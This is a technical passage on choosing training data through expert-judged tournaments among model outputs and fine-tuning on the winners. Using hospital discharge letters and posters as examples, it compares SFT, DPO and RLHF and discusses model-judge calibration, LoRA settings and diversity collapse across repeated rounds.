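*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested how the choice of pairs affects the trained model. It compared nine methods of choosing two answers to each prompt from those given by a pool of 30 models. In most methods, a model judge decided which of the two was better. The study then used each resulting dataset to train one model by DPO and a separate reward model. The table shows some of the gains over the starting model, in percentage points.

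| Pair chosen for each prompt | DPO model, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers at random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Two answers predicted to be strong | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| The best and worst of all the answers | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| One answer predicted to be strong and one predicted to be weak | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| A large model's answer over a small model's, with no judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |

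Pairs in which both answers were strong did worse than random pairs. Pairs with a wide gap in quality did much better, and 5,000 to 10,000 of them gave a better DPO model than 60,000 random pairs. Always preferring the large model's answer worked well for DPO but badly for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the reward model's poor result to a lack of variety.

This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues, who found that the gap hardly mattered. But even their narrow-gap pairs differed clearly in quality, while two strong answers may be almost equal. Both results are consistent with pairing a good winner with a clearly worse loser, without seeking out the worst possible one.

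The final of a bracket is therefore often a poor source of DPO pairs, because both letters have already won twice. A over H is probably a better choice, since H lost to E, which lost to D, which lost to A. No expert has compared A and H directly, but one more expert vote per prompt would check the inferred preference. The team should also compare the average length of winners and losers. *T-pro 2.0* reports that its reward model got worse when one side of the pairs was usually longer, apparently because it learned to score responses by length.

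### Balance, duplicates and held-out prompts

A minimum standard removes more of the hard prompts than the easy ones. Suppose half of 500 notes describe routine stays and half describe complicated ones, and reviewers accept 90% of the routine winners but only 50% of the complicated ones. The curated set then has 225 routine letters and 125 complicated ones, so the complicated share falls from 50% to 36%. To restore the balance, the hospital can collect more complicated notes, generate more letters for them or limit the number of routine notes. Lowering the standard for complicated notes would also restore it, but would train the model on bad letters.

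*T-pro 2.0* had a similar problem on a larger scale, cutting about 14 million instructions to 468,000. The developers balanced these across six subjects and three levels of difficulty. They removed the lowest-scoring 10% separately within each source, so that no source lost a larger share than another.

Near-duplicates give one kind of example too much weight. It is best to remove duplicate prompts before the tournament, since each one requires seven matches. *T-pro 2.0* used hashing, which quickly finds texts that share most of their wording, and a similarity search that can also catch paraphrases. After the tournament, the team should check the winners for duplicates. If 40 of 60 winning posters have the same layout, the model may learn to use that layout for every brief.

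The team also needs to keep some prompts out of training so that it can test the model on them later. It should choose these at random before the tournament. If it chose them from the prompts that survived every filter, the test would leave out the cases the model handles worst. All the notes about one patient, or all the briefs from one client, should go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model could do well on the test by repeating details from training.

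### Records

Keeping all the letters and votes lets the team change its mind later without paying for another tournament.

| What to store | Why |
|---|---|
| The prompt, its source and its patient or client group | To check balance and keep held-out prompts separate |
| All eight candidates, including the losers | To train a reward model or use DPO later |
| The model's version, settings and random seed | To know which model wrote the candidates and reproduce them |
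| The draw and every vote, with the rater's code | To recalculate results if a rater turns out to be unreliable |
| A model judge's version, instructions and answers in both orders | To remove its votes if it fails a later check |
| Whether each pair is observed or inferred | To train with and without the inferred pairs |
| The accept-or-reject vote and the reason for any exclusion | To see which prompts the model handles badly |

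The saved results should include the version of the model that produced each output, which is easy to forget. After fine-tuning, the model will make different mistakes, so the old losing outputs become less useful as examples of what to avoid. With discharge notes, the hospital should also remove patients' names and other identifying details before it saves anything.

### Stretching expert votes with model judges

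Model judges are cheap, but their quality depends on the task. In *TASTE*, they hardly did better than guessing on graphic design. A team should therefore test a judge on matches its own experts have decided before using it.

#### Calibration

The hospital could draw 200 first-round matches at random, collect three nurses' votes on each, and have the judge decide the same matches. It could then compare how often the judge agrees with a nurse with how often two nurses agree with each other. With 200 matches and 75% agreement, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The nurses' votes also count in the tournament.

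Much smaller tests are hard to interpret. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of 10 pairs of research reports. A model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The 95% interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%, so the judge may be no better than another expert at matching an expert's choices.

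The random draw matters because if researchers select items on which raters disagreed, agreement among those raters will be low by construction, as *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) points out. A judge can then seem better than the raters when it isn't, and the paper finds the same illusion with a human judge.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. *T-pro 2.0* tried five sets of instructions, and scores on the Russian RewardBench 2 ranged from 0.637 to 0.776. A team that tries several versions should test its final choice on new matches, because the highest score will partly reflect luck.

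#### Both orders, and experts for close matches

The judge should see each pair in both orders. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four judges that had to pick a winner chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs. Adding an "Equal" option and having the judge reflect on each criterion reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65%.

If the judge changes its choice when the letters are swapped, or answers "Equal", the match should go to experts. *SCOPE* (2026) formalizes this. It uses both orders to estimate the judge's uncertainty, leaves uncertain pairs undecided and keeps the expected error rate on the rest below a chosen limit. This guarantee assumes that new matches resemble the calibration matches, so calibrating on first-round matches doesn't cover finals, where the letters are usually closer in quality. The judge should also compare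 only two letters at a time, because *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) finds that confidence limits that work for pairs become unreliable with more candidates.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, a judge that always picks the longer letter will give the same answer whichever letter it sees first. In the study of summaries, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, and this fell to 57% after the researchers equalised the lengths.

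Suppose the hospital uses a judge only in the first round, which has 2,000 matches for 500 notes. The judge is consistent on 70% of these, and three nurses vote on each of the other 600 and on all 1,500 later matches. This takes 6,300 expert votes instead of 10,500. Again assuming seven equal rivals, the best letter's chance of winning falls from 60% to 55% if the judge's consistent answers are right 75% of the time, and to 45% if they are right only 54% of the time. A knockout with one expert vote per match takes 3,500 votes and gives the best letter a 42% chance, almost as good as the 45%.

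#### Refine-n-Judge

*Refine-n-Judge* uses no experts. A single model rewrites the answer and judges the result, stopping when it prefers the old version to the new one or after ten rounds. Each round therefore compares the best answer so far with one new version, and SFT uses only the final answer.

Four model judges compared two Llama models tuned on these answers with the same models tuned on the original answers.

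| Judge | Win rate, 8B model | Win rate, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| Gemini | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude | 62.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.3% | 72.1% |

(The 70% quoted earlier for the 8B model under GPT-4 comes from the paper's introduction. Its detailed results give 61.6%.)

The highest figures come from Llama 3.3 70B, which the paper names as an example of a model that both rewrites and judges. If it prepared this training data, it was judging data partly shaped by its own preferences. The other three judges also preferred the refined data, so this bias is less likely to explain the whole effect. But all four judges are models, so the results don't show that people would agree.

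The judge was also least reliable on close calls. When the researchers repeated its comparisons in random order, its preference for the first rewrite always held. On the last comparison, which decided when to stop, it picked the same winner only about half the time. If the choice matters, a team with a few experts should have them judge these close matches.

### From 500 prompts to a curated set

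The table below shows how many of the hospital's 500 notes remain after each filter. All the numbers are illustrative. If half the letters entering the brackets are usable and each match has three votes, 92% of the winners are usable. The reviewing nurse accepts 90% of the usable winners and 20% of the others. At this rate, a hospital would need about 900 notes to get 500 training examples.

| Step | Notes removed | Notes left |
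|---|---|---|
| Collect discharge notes | – | 500 |
| Remove near-duplicate notes | 20 | 480 |
| Set aside held-out notes for testing | 80 | 400 |
| Drop notes for which too few letters pass the filter | 16 | 384 |
| Run 384 brackets (2,688 matches) | 0 | 384 |
| Drop notes whose winner the nurse rejects | 60 | 324 |
| Remove winners that nearly copy another winner | 14 | 310 |
| Limit the number of notes from any one ward | 30 | 280 |
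| **Curated set for SFT** | | **280 winning letters** |
| **Pairs available from the same brackets** | | **1,960 observed and 1,400 inferred** |

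## Fine-tuning on the winners

The hospital now has 280 discharge notes, each with a winning letter that a nurse has approved. Its engineers hold back 30 of these pairs to compare training settings and train on the other 250. They don't use the 80 test notes for either step, because choosing settings on those would make the final test too easy.

### The training objective

For a language model, SFT raises the probability of each token, meaning a word or word fragment, in the winning letters. It does this by reducing the following loss:

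loss = −Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the note and *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token of the winning letter. Suppose a letter had three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The probability of the letter is the product, 0.36, and the loss is −ln 0.36, or 1.02. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, the letter's probability rises to 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.51. Two-thirds of that fall comes from the first token, which had the lowest initial probability.

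The poster studio needs a different loss. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. The probability of a finished picture is hard to calculate, because it is a sum over every path from noise to that picture. Training therefore uses a simpler task:

1. Take a winning poster and its brief.
2. Choose a noise level *t* at random and add random noise ε to the poster.
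3. Have the model predict the noise from the noisy poster *x*ₜ, the brief *c* and the level *t*.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the squared error, ‖ε − ε̂(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*)‖², where ε̂ is the prediction.

If the noise in two pixels is 0.5 and −1.0 and the model predicts 0.3 and −0.8, the loss for those pixels is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. A model that predicts the noise in winning posters well tends to produce similar posters when it starts from pure noise.

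Copying winners makes further winners more likely, even though neither loss has a term for winning. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a short proof for the case where every output either succeeds or fails. For each successful output, let *u* be the new model's probability of producing it divided by the old model's. The new model's chance of success rises with the average of *u* over the old model's successes, and *u* is never less than 1 + ln *u*. SFT raises the average of ln *u*, so it raises a lower bound on the new model's chance of success.

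This minimum is a good guide only while the model stays close to its starting point. When *u* is 1.5, 1 + ln *u* is 1.41, but when *u* is 4, it is only 2.39. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a related limit. Leaving out the losers makes training stable but keeps the model near the distribution that produced the examples, so further progress requires new candidates.

### Choosing the settings

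#### Full training or a small adapter

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small adapter instead. As *LoRA Fine-Tuned Models for Control Systems Course Q&A* (2026) explains, LoRA leaves each large weight matrix unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices. Training adjusts only the thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices of rank 64 have about 524,000 in total, or 3% as many. The team can store the adapter separately and remove it if the tuned model turns out worse.

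In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They used four sets of 5,000 examples from customers of their company, Baseten. The examples resemble tournament winners because a model had drafted each one and revised it until it passed the customer's evaluation. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement. In a separate test of finished outputs, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better. LoRA is therefore the sensible default for a small curated set.

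#### Learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best rate was 0.001 for LoRA across all the model sizes and around 0.00003 for full fine-tuning. This is consistent with *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), which gives LoRA's usual rates as 10 to 100 times those of full fine-tuning. At 0.003, some LoRA runs became unstable, particularly with larger models. Gradually lowering the rate during training also helped, and at 0.001 it beat a constant rate in all six comparisons.

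Researchers have published many variants of LoRA, but *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) finds that the variants reach similar peak performance once each has a suitable learning rate, so trying three learning rates is probably a better use of time than trying three variants.

With 16 examples per adjustment, one pass through the hospital's 250 letters gives only 16 adjustments, compared with 313 for a set of 5,000 examples, so the recommended rate may leave the model almost unchanged after one pass. The engineers can use fewer examples per adjustment, and they should compare a few settings on the 30 letters they held back. The studio also needs its own trial, because O'Neill and colleagues tested only language models.

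#### Number of passes

Training on the examples repeatedly teaches the model their exact wording as well as their qualities. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, the loss on held-out examples was lowest after about two passes, and by eight passes it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Output quality, as scored by each customer's evaluation, didn't fall as the loss rose, so a higher loss alone would be a poor reason to reject a longer run.

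Fine-tuning more clearly harmed the model's other abilities. After two passes through the training data, one 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.73 on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as length limits. After eight passes, it scored 0.34. Training on one customer's task also lowered the scores on every other customer's task, by 0.05 to 0.44. LoRA didn't prevent this. The harm matters little if the hospital uses the tuned model only for discharge letters, but it matters a lot if staff also rely on the model to answer questions.

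New examples were better than repeated ones. One pass over 10,000 examples gave a lower loss than two passes over 5,000 in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 16%. The hospital needs another 1,750 matches to select 250 more notes, so it has more reason to repeat examples than a company that can get new ones easily.

#### Mixing in original data

A team can also protect the model's other abilities by mixing some of its original training data into the curated set. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models (41 million to 1.27 billion parameters) on specialised text such as emails or scientific papers. Without any original data, the models got worse at predicting general text. When 1% of the mixture was original data, they barely got worse, and they learned the specialised text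 just as well.

Their formula for the forgetting shows how strong the effect is. The increase in loss on general text is roughly proportional to

*D*^β / ((1 + *Bp*)*N*)^α

where *D* is the amount of specialised text, *N* is the size of the model, *p* is the share of original data and the other letters are constants for each type of text. Adding original data therefore has the same effect on forgetting as using a larger model. For scientific papers, *B* is 544 and α is 0.74, so with *p* at 1% the model forgets as little as one 6.4 times its size, and this term falls by three-quarters.

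The 1% figure doesn't apply directly to a tiny curated set. Bethune and colleagues trained for 12,000 steps, so 1% could amount to thousands of different passages, whereas 1% of 250 letters is two or three. Ten percent seems a more reasonable start for the hospital. Most teams don't have the model's original training data, but they can use general examples of the same kind or the untuned model's answers to ordinary requests.

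| Setting | Starting point for 250 letters |
|---|---|
| Method | LoRA with a rank of 32 or 64 |
| Learning rate | 0.001, falling gradually. Also try 0.0003. |
| Examples per adjustment | 8 |
| Passes | Two, then four if the letters have hardly changed. Save a copy after each pass. |
| Other data | About 25 general examples |

### What one round does

Training on the winners of eight-letter brackets aims at the letters that best-of-eight selection would pick. Suppose that a letter is better than a share *u* of the letters the model could write for the same note. Best-of-*n* selection multiplies that letter's probability by

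*n* × *u*^(*n* − 1)

With eight candidates, the best letter becomes eight times as likely and the median letter one-sixteenth as likely. Any letter below about the 74th percentile becomes less likely.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier among the winners. The average of ln *u* among winners is −1/*n*, which gives

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The target's distance from the original model is 0.19 nats for two candidates, 0.64 for four, 1.20 for eight and 1.84 for 16, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. Doubling the bracket from eight to 16 candidates increases this distance by only about half.

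Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, gives an upper limit on the KL divergence. If a model can produce only two posters, each half the time, best-of-eight selection picks the better one 99.6% of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.67 nats, and it can't exceed 0.69 however many candidates the model draws. For long letters, which a model almost never repeats word for word, the formula is very close to the true value. The upper limit also holds when votes are noisy, since a letter can't win unless the model has written it.

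A low limit is reassuring because a model that stays close to its starting point usually keeps most of its abilities. But the limit applies to the target, not the trained model. With 250 examples, the model may fall short of the target or memorise particular letters, and the formula doesn't cover requests unlike those in the curated set. If the model did reach the target, then by the *n*/(*n* + 1) rule its letters would beat the original model's up to 89% of the time.

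#### How quickly a trait spreads

Suppose 20% of a model's letters have a trait nurses favour, such as listing the medicines in a table. A perfect selector choosing from four letters picks one with a table whenever there is one. All four lack a table with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, so 59% of the winners have one. If training reproduces this share exactly, the second round starts at 59%. All four letters then lack a table only 0.41⁴, or 3%, of the time, and the share of winners with a table rises to 97%.

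Selection is slower in practice. If each note has two letters and raters pick the one with a table 75% of the time when only one has it, the share of letters with a table rises from 20% to 28%, an increase of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8.

| Selection | Start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four, no errors | 20% | 59% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| Two candidates, raters right 75% of the time | 20% | 28% | 38% | 50% |
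| Knockout of eight, one such vote a match | 20% | 50% | 84% | 97% |

One knockout of eight has the same effect as three rounds of training on pairs, because its winner has come through three votes.

The same arithmetic applies to habits of style. If 20% of letters open with "We hope you are feeling better" and these letters win 55% of matches against letters without that opening, a knockout of eight raises their share to 25% after one round of training, 31% after two and 52% after five. Nobody would notice a preference this slight in the votes. Such preferences are probably common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes a "typicality bias" in which raters systematically prefer familiar text to new text.

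The team can look for this before training, without collecting more votes, by comparing the winners with all the candidates. The hospital ran 384 brackets. If 20% of all candidates have the opening and the brackets don't favour it, about 20% of the winners should have it too, give or take 2 points. A share of 25% would be a warning that the brackets favour the opening. The team could then remove it from some of the winners, or tell the model to leave it out when writing the next set of candidates.

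### Repeating the process

After one round, a team can draw new candidates from the tuned model, hold new tournaments and train again. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the long-run effect of repeating this process. Its motivating example is image services that show a user four pictures and keep the one the user picks, but the same mathematics describes a curated set.

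In their model, the generator draws *K* candidates. Each candidate has a reward *r*, which has the same role as the Bradley–Terry quality score, and the user picks candidate *k* with probability

e^(*r*ₖ) / (e^(*r*₁) + … + e^(*r*_K))

With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The next generator is then assumed to learn the distribution of the picks exactly, which no real training run does.

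The average reward must rise, because users pick high-reward outputs more often than the generator makes them. Ferbach and colleagues measure the reward as e^*r* and prove that each round adds at least

((*K* − 1)/*K*) × variance of e^*r* / largest possible e^*r*

So the model improves most while its outputs still differ in quality. Because the reward has a maximum, the total gain over all rounds is finite. Each gain is at least a fixed fraction of the variance, so the variance must shrink to zero. In the end, the model produces only outputs with the highest reward that it could reach at the start. Kinds of output that tie for that reward keep their original relative proportions.

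#### The link with RLHF

With very many candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^*r* and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After *t* rounds the multiplier is e^(*tr*). The ideal solution in RLHF multiplies each probability by e^(*r*/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The two multipliers are equal when β = 1/*t*, so one round matches RLHF with a penalty weight of 1, and five rounds match a weight of 0.2.

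If two kinds of letter are equally common at first and differ by 0.8 in reward, then with very many candidates the better kind makes up 69% of the output after one round, 92% after three and 98% after five. With two candidates, one round gives only 59%, so a small *K* slows the shift toward the better kind. A knockout among eight candidates would give 77%, more than a single choice among unlimited candidates, because noisy raters choose three times instead of once.

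Because of this equivalence, repeated SFT on winners carries the known risks of optimising a reward. Each extra round weakens the constraint keeping the model close to the original, even though the training code contains no reward model or penalty.

#### What real data preserves

Ferbach and colleagues also studied training on a mixture of curated outputs and a fixed reference set. The reference set can be real data or outputs from the original model. They prove that the average reward still ends up above its starting value. If the mixture has λ curated examples for every reference example, and λ is below 1/(*K* − 1), the KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds

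−log(1 − λ(*K* − 1))

For eight candidates and a λ of 0.1, this limit is 1.20 nats, the same as for a single round of best-of-eight, and it holds for any number of rounds. But a λ of 0.1 means that only 9% of the training data is curated. The guarantee disappears once the curated share reaches one in eight, so it doesn't cover a team that trains mostly on winners.

Experiments suggest that less reference data can be enough. Ferbach and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. In each round, the generator made 50,000 pictures and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the picture showed an aeroplane, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. A second reward, the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, was not meant to favour any class, but the classes still became increasingly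 uneven because the classifier is more confident about some of them. When two-thirds of the data was real, the classes stayed roughly equal and the reward rose before levelling off.

The second experiment is more worrying for a tournament. A panel that asks only for clear posters could still gradually remove whole kinds of event whose posters are harder to make clear.

#### Raters with different tastes

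The collapse depends on everyone having the same preference. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) analysed a version with two rewards, where the first determines a share *q* of the choices and the second determines the rest. They prove that the model can settle on a mixture of the outputs each reward scores highest, with the first reward's top outputs making up a share close to *q*. This requires the two groups of top outputs to be clearly different, so that a choice based on one reward rarely makes the other's top outputs more likely, and outputs outside both groups to become less likely in every round.

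They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with preferences for different classes. The table shows the spread of the final pictures over classes, measured by entropy, which is 0 when every picture is in one class and 2.30 when the pictures are split equally among all ten. It also shows FID, a measure of image quality in which lower is better.

| Preferences | Class entropy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03 | 100.0 |
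| Two, deciding 30% and 70% of choices | 0.04 | 83.2 |
| Two, deciding 40% and 60% | 0.79 | 80.2 |
| Two, deciding 50% each | 1.10 | 77.6 |
| Five, deciding 20% each | 1.69 | 35.9 |

Balanced preferences clearly helped. The 30–70 result is less encouraging. A stable mixture of two classes in those proportions would have an entropy of 0.61, but the actual entropy is close to that of total collapse. Minority preferences may therefore need more protection in practice than the theory suggests.

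Majority voting can leave a minority style underrepresented among the winners. Suppose that 60% of designers prefer light posters and 40% prefer dark ones. If one designer decides each bracket, about 60% of the winners will be light. If five designers vote on a final between a light and a dark poster, the light one wins 68% of the time. A studio that wants to keep both styles should therefore give each whole bracket to designers with similar tastes, as long as the brief suits either style.

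#### Preferences that change

Raters may also get used to what the model produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulate this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* by moving the user's preference slightly towards the model's average output after each round. They prove that without reference data, any kind of output can take over completely if it starts with a large enough advantage, a result they call "winner lock-in". With enough reference data, the model and the preference settle at a single outcome wherever they start.

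In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a user who began by preferring aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. A user who preferred cats had a similar effect on the share of cats. Ferbach and colleagues' results show that a fixed preference would have done much the same, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of drift. When 90% of each training set was real pictures, the classes stayed close to equal for both users. The proof doesn't cover that case, because for a user as decisive as the simulated one, its condition would allow less than one curated example in ten billion.

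Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. When half the data was an even sample of real pictures, all four ended below 8%. When only a third was real but the sample favoured the classes at risk, they ended between 8.4% and 11.3%. A hospital that worries about losing good letters for rare conditions should therefore mix in old letters about those conditions rather than a random sample.

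(All these results concern one model that trains on its own outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) extends the analysis to several models that train on one another's.)

#### How to run a second round

The simplest precaution is to restart each round from the original model. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains AI agents to use computers, does this to avoid drift. The latest model produces new examples, and the original model is then trained on the examples from every round so far. In the table example with a perfect selector, the second training set would combine winners at 59% and 97%. If the two sets were the same size, the share would rise to 78% instead of 97%.

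### Loss of diversity and quality

Even one round makes outputs more alike. Some of this is intended, since a model that stops writing bad letters has less variety. It becomes harmful when good letters also become alike, because the experts in the next tournament then have little to choose from among eight similar candidates.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much answers differed in meaning in Olmo 3, a family of open language models with copies saved after each stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. SFT on reasoning examples from only two teacher models removed 62% of the original diversity. A version whose SFT data came from a wider range of sources was 38% below the original. The comparison isn't clean, because the second version started from the first, but it suggests that narrow training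 data causes much of the loss. A curated set from one model and one panel of raters is narrow in the same way, although it is thousands of times smaller than Olmo's.

The loss of variety is easy to miss. On a creative-writing task, the variety of wording in one version rose from 0.23 to 0.80 over its training, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories used different words to say similar things, and they beat the original model's stories more than 97% of the time. A team should therefore compare the ideas or layouts in several outputs for the same prompt, because a count of repeated phrases could fail to show the loss.

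Choosing less predictable examples may slow the loss of variety. *No Model Required* (2026) describes six successive rounds in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 80 documents and trained on 40 of them. Keeping the 40 least predictable documents reduced the collapse. Unpredictable text isn't necessarily good, so in a tournament this rule is best used only to break ties between letters that the raters find equal. In reinforcement learning, *UloRL* (2025) preserved variety by not training on tokens that the model already gave a probability above 99%. A team could try the same in SFT, since the model learns almost nothing from those tokens.

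#### A warning from image models

Training an image generator on generated pictures can also lower the quality of its output, whichever pictures the raters choose. In *GameLabel-10K*, Zhou (2024) asked players of a mobile strategy game to pick the better of two pictures that the image generator Flux Schnell had made for the same prompt. In three weeks, 188 players cast almost 10,000 votes. Zhou then used LoRA to fine-tune Flux on the preferred pictures.

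The tuned model followed prompts better, but its pictures looked noticeably worse. To check whether bad votes were to blame, Zhou also tuned Flux on its own pictures without any selection, and saw a similar loss of quality. So it seems that training on generated pictures caused the damage, and that the votes only improved how well the model followed prompts. The evidence for both effects consists of example pictures, not measurements. The model is also two years old, so the result doesn't predict what will happen with a current one.

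Zhou's check is worth copying. The studio can train a second model with the same settings on one randomly chosen poster from each bracket. This needs no more votes, and any fault that appears in both models comes from the training, not the designers' choices.

### Learning from positive examples alone

Plain SFT pulls a model towards the winners but doesn't push it away from anything. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, add a push without asking anyone to label bad pictures. Their method, Diffusion-DRO, treats the model's own current outputs as the examples to move away from. In simplified form, its loss is

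‖ε − ε̂(winner)‖² − ‖ε̂_old(own output) − ε̂(own output)‖²

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on a noisy version of a winning picture. For the second term, a slightly older copy of the model partly generates a picture, and both the older copy and the current model predict the noise in it. The loss falls as the current model's prediction moves away from the older copy's. The second term starts at zero because the two models are identical. The developers update the older copy at regular intervals. A cut-off stops the loss from rewarding this difference once the current model clearly favours the winners over its own outputs. Otherwise, the model could keep lowering its loss just by becoming more different from the older copy.

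The researchers tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator, with 500 example pictures. An automatic scorer had chosen the pictures from a public dataset, so no experts took part. The researchers then used four other scorers to compare the results with those of plain SFT on the same pictures.

| Scorer | Prompts from the same source | Prompts from another benchmark |
|---|---|---|
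| PickScore (predicts people's choices) | 71% | 71% |
| Aesthetic score | 58% | 57% |
| CLIP score (match to the prompt) | 66% | 65% |
| ImageReward (predicts people's choices) | 58% | 62% |

(The figures are the share of pictures on which Diffusion-DRO beat plain SFT.)

Diffusion-DRO's advantage over plain SFT is consistent, but only automatic scorers measured it. People in a user study preferred Diffusion-DRO's pictures to the untuned model's 75% of the time, but the study didn't include plain SFT. Part of the advantage is that plain SFT made pictures match their prompts less well, as measured by CLIP, while Diffusion-DRO left the match about the same, scoring higher than the untuned model on 48% of prompts.

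Diffusion-DRO may help less after a tournament. The 500 pictures came from an existing dataset, whereas a bracket's winner is one of the model's own outputs. Pushing the model away from its outputs could therefore also push it away from qualities the winners share. The method is also most useful when a team has good examples and no bad ones, but the hospital has seven losing letters for every winner, and experts have already judged them.

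## How it compares with RLHF and direct preference optimisation

The nurses decided 2,688 matches, but SFT trains only on the 250 winning letters in the training set. DPO and RLHF would use more of the information in the same votes, but they need more compute, and mistakes in the votes can do more damage.

### Two other ways to use the votes

#### A reward model and reinforcement learning

For RLHF, the hospital first trains a reward model on the matches. If letter *w* beat letter *l* for note *x*, training reduces the loss

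−log σ(*r*(*x*, *w*) − *r*(*x*, *l*))

where *r* is the reward model's score and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), the Bradley–Terry formula. If *w* scores 0.8 more than *l*, the model gives *w* a 69% chance of winning and the loss is 0.37. All 384 brackets can contribute to this training, including the 60 whose winner the reviewing nurse rejected. A poor letter that beats a worse one still shows what nurses prefer.

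The generator then writes new letters, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

Here *y* is a new letter, *p* is the generator in training, *q* is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose the generator starts by writing two kinds of letter equally often, one scoring 0.8 and the other 0. With β at 0.5, an unchanged generator gets 0.40. A generator that wrote only the better kind would average 0.80, but a penalty of 0.35 would reduce this to 0.45. The best result is 0.55, which the generator gets by writing the better kind 83% of the time.

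#### DPO

DPO starts from the same objective. Wallace, Dang and colleagues, in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the steps. The generator that maximises the objective gives each letter the probability

*p*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) × e^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Nobody can calculate *Z*(*x*), because it is a sum over every possible letter. But the formula can be rearranged to give the score:

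*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) + β log *Z*(*x*)

Two letters in a match answer the same note, so *Z*(*x*) is the same for both and cancels out of the difference between their scores. Putting that difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log(*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)) − β log(*p*(*l*)/*q*(*l*)))

In theory, DPO and RLHF train towards the same generator, but in practice they learn from different letters. DPO uses only the letters in the recorded pairs, while RLHF has the generator write new ones throughout training. RLHF can therefore find good letters that nobody has compared, but also bad letters that the reward model scores too highly.

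With β at 0.1, DPO has to raise the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's about 59,000-fold to give the winner a 75% chance of beating the loser. Spread over a letter of 400 tokens, however, the change is less than 3% per token.

For images, Wallace and colleagues replace the probabilities with errors in predicting noise. Let *W* be the tuned model's error on the winning picture minus the frozen model's, and let *L* be the same difference for the losing picture. The loss is then

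−log σ(−β(*W* − *L*))

The model can reduce this loss by getting better at removing noise from winners or worse at removing it from losers. The differences in error are tiny, so β has to be large. Wallace and colleagues found that 2,000 to 5,000 worked well. With β at 2,000, a *W* of −0.0002 and an *L* of 0.0001 are enough to give the winner a 65% chance.

### What happens to the losing outputs

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear-DPO* that each DPO step for an image generator amounts to SFT on the winner plus SFT in reverse on the loser. The more wrong the model is about the pair, the larger the step. When the model gives the recorded winner a 50% chance of winning, the step is half the maximum size. At 95% it is a twentieth of the maximum, so the pair has little further effect. DPO for text works the same way.

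DPO trains the model away from the losers, which is useful when they share a fault. Suppose 30% of candidate letters leave out a side effect, but only 5% of the winners do. SFT trains the model to reproduce the winners, so its target rate is 5%. DPO can reduce the rate further, because in most pairs where only one letter has the fault, that letter is the loser.

This push can also make the winner less likely, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two letters' probabilities and still improves if the loser's falls by a larger factor. Halving the winner's probability and quartering the loser's gives the same loss as doubling the winner's and leaving the loser's alone. The lost probability goes to other letters, which may be worse than both. SFT can't fail in this way, because its loss rises whenever the winners become less likely.

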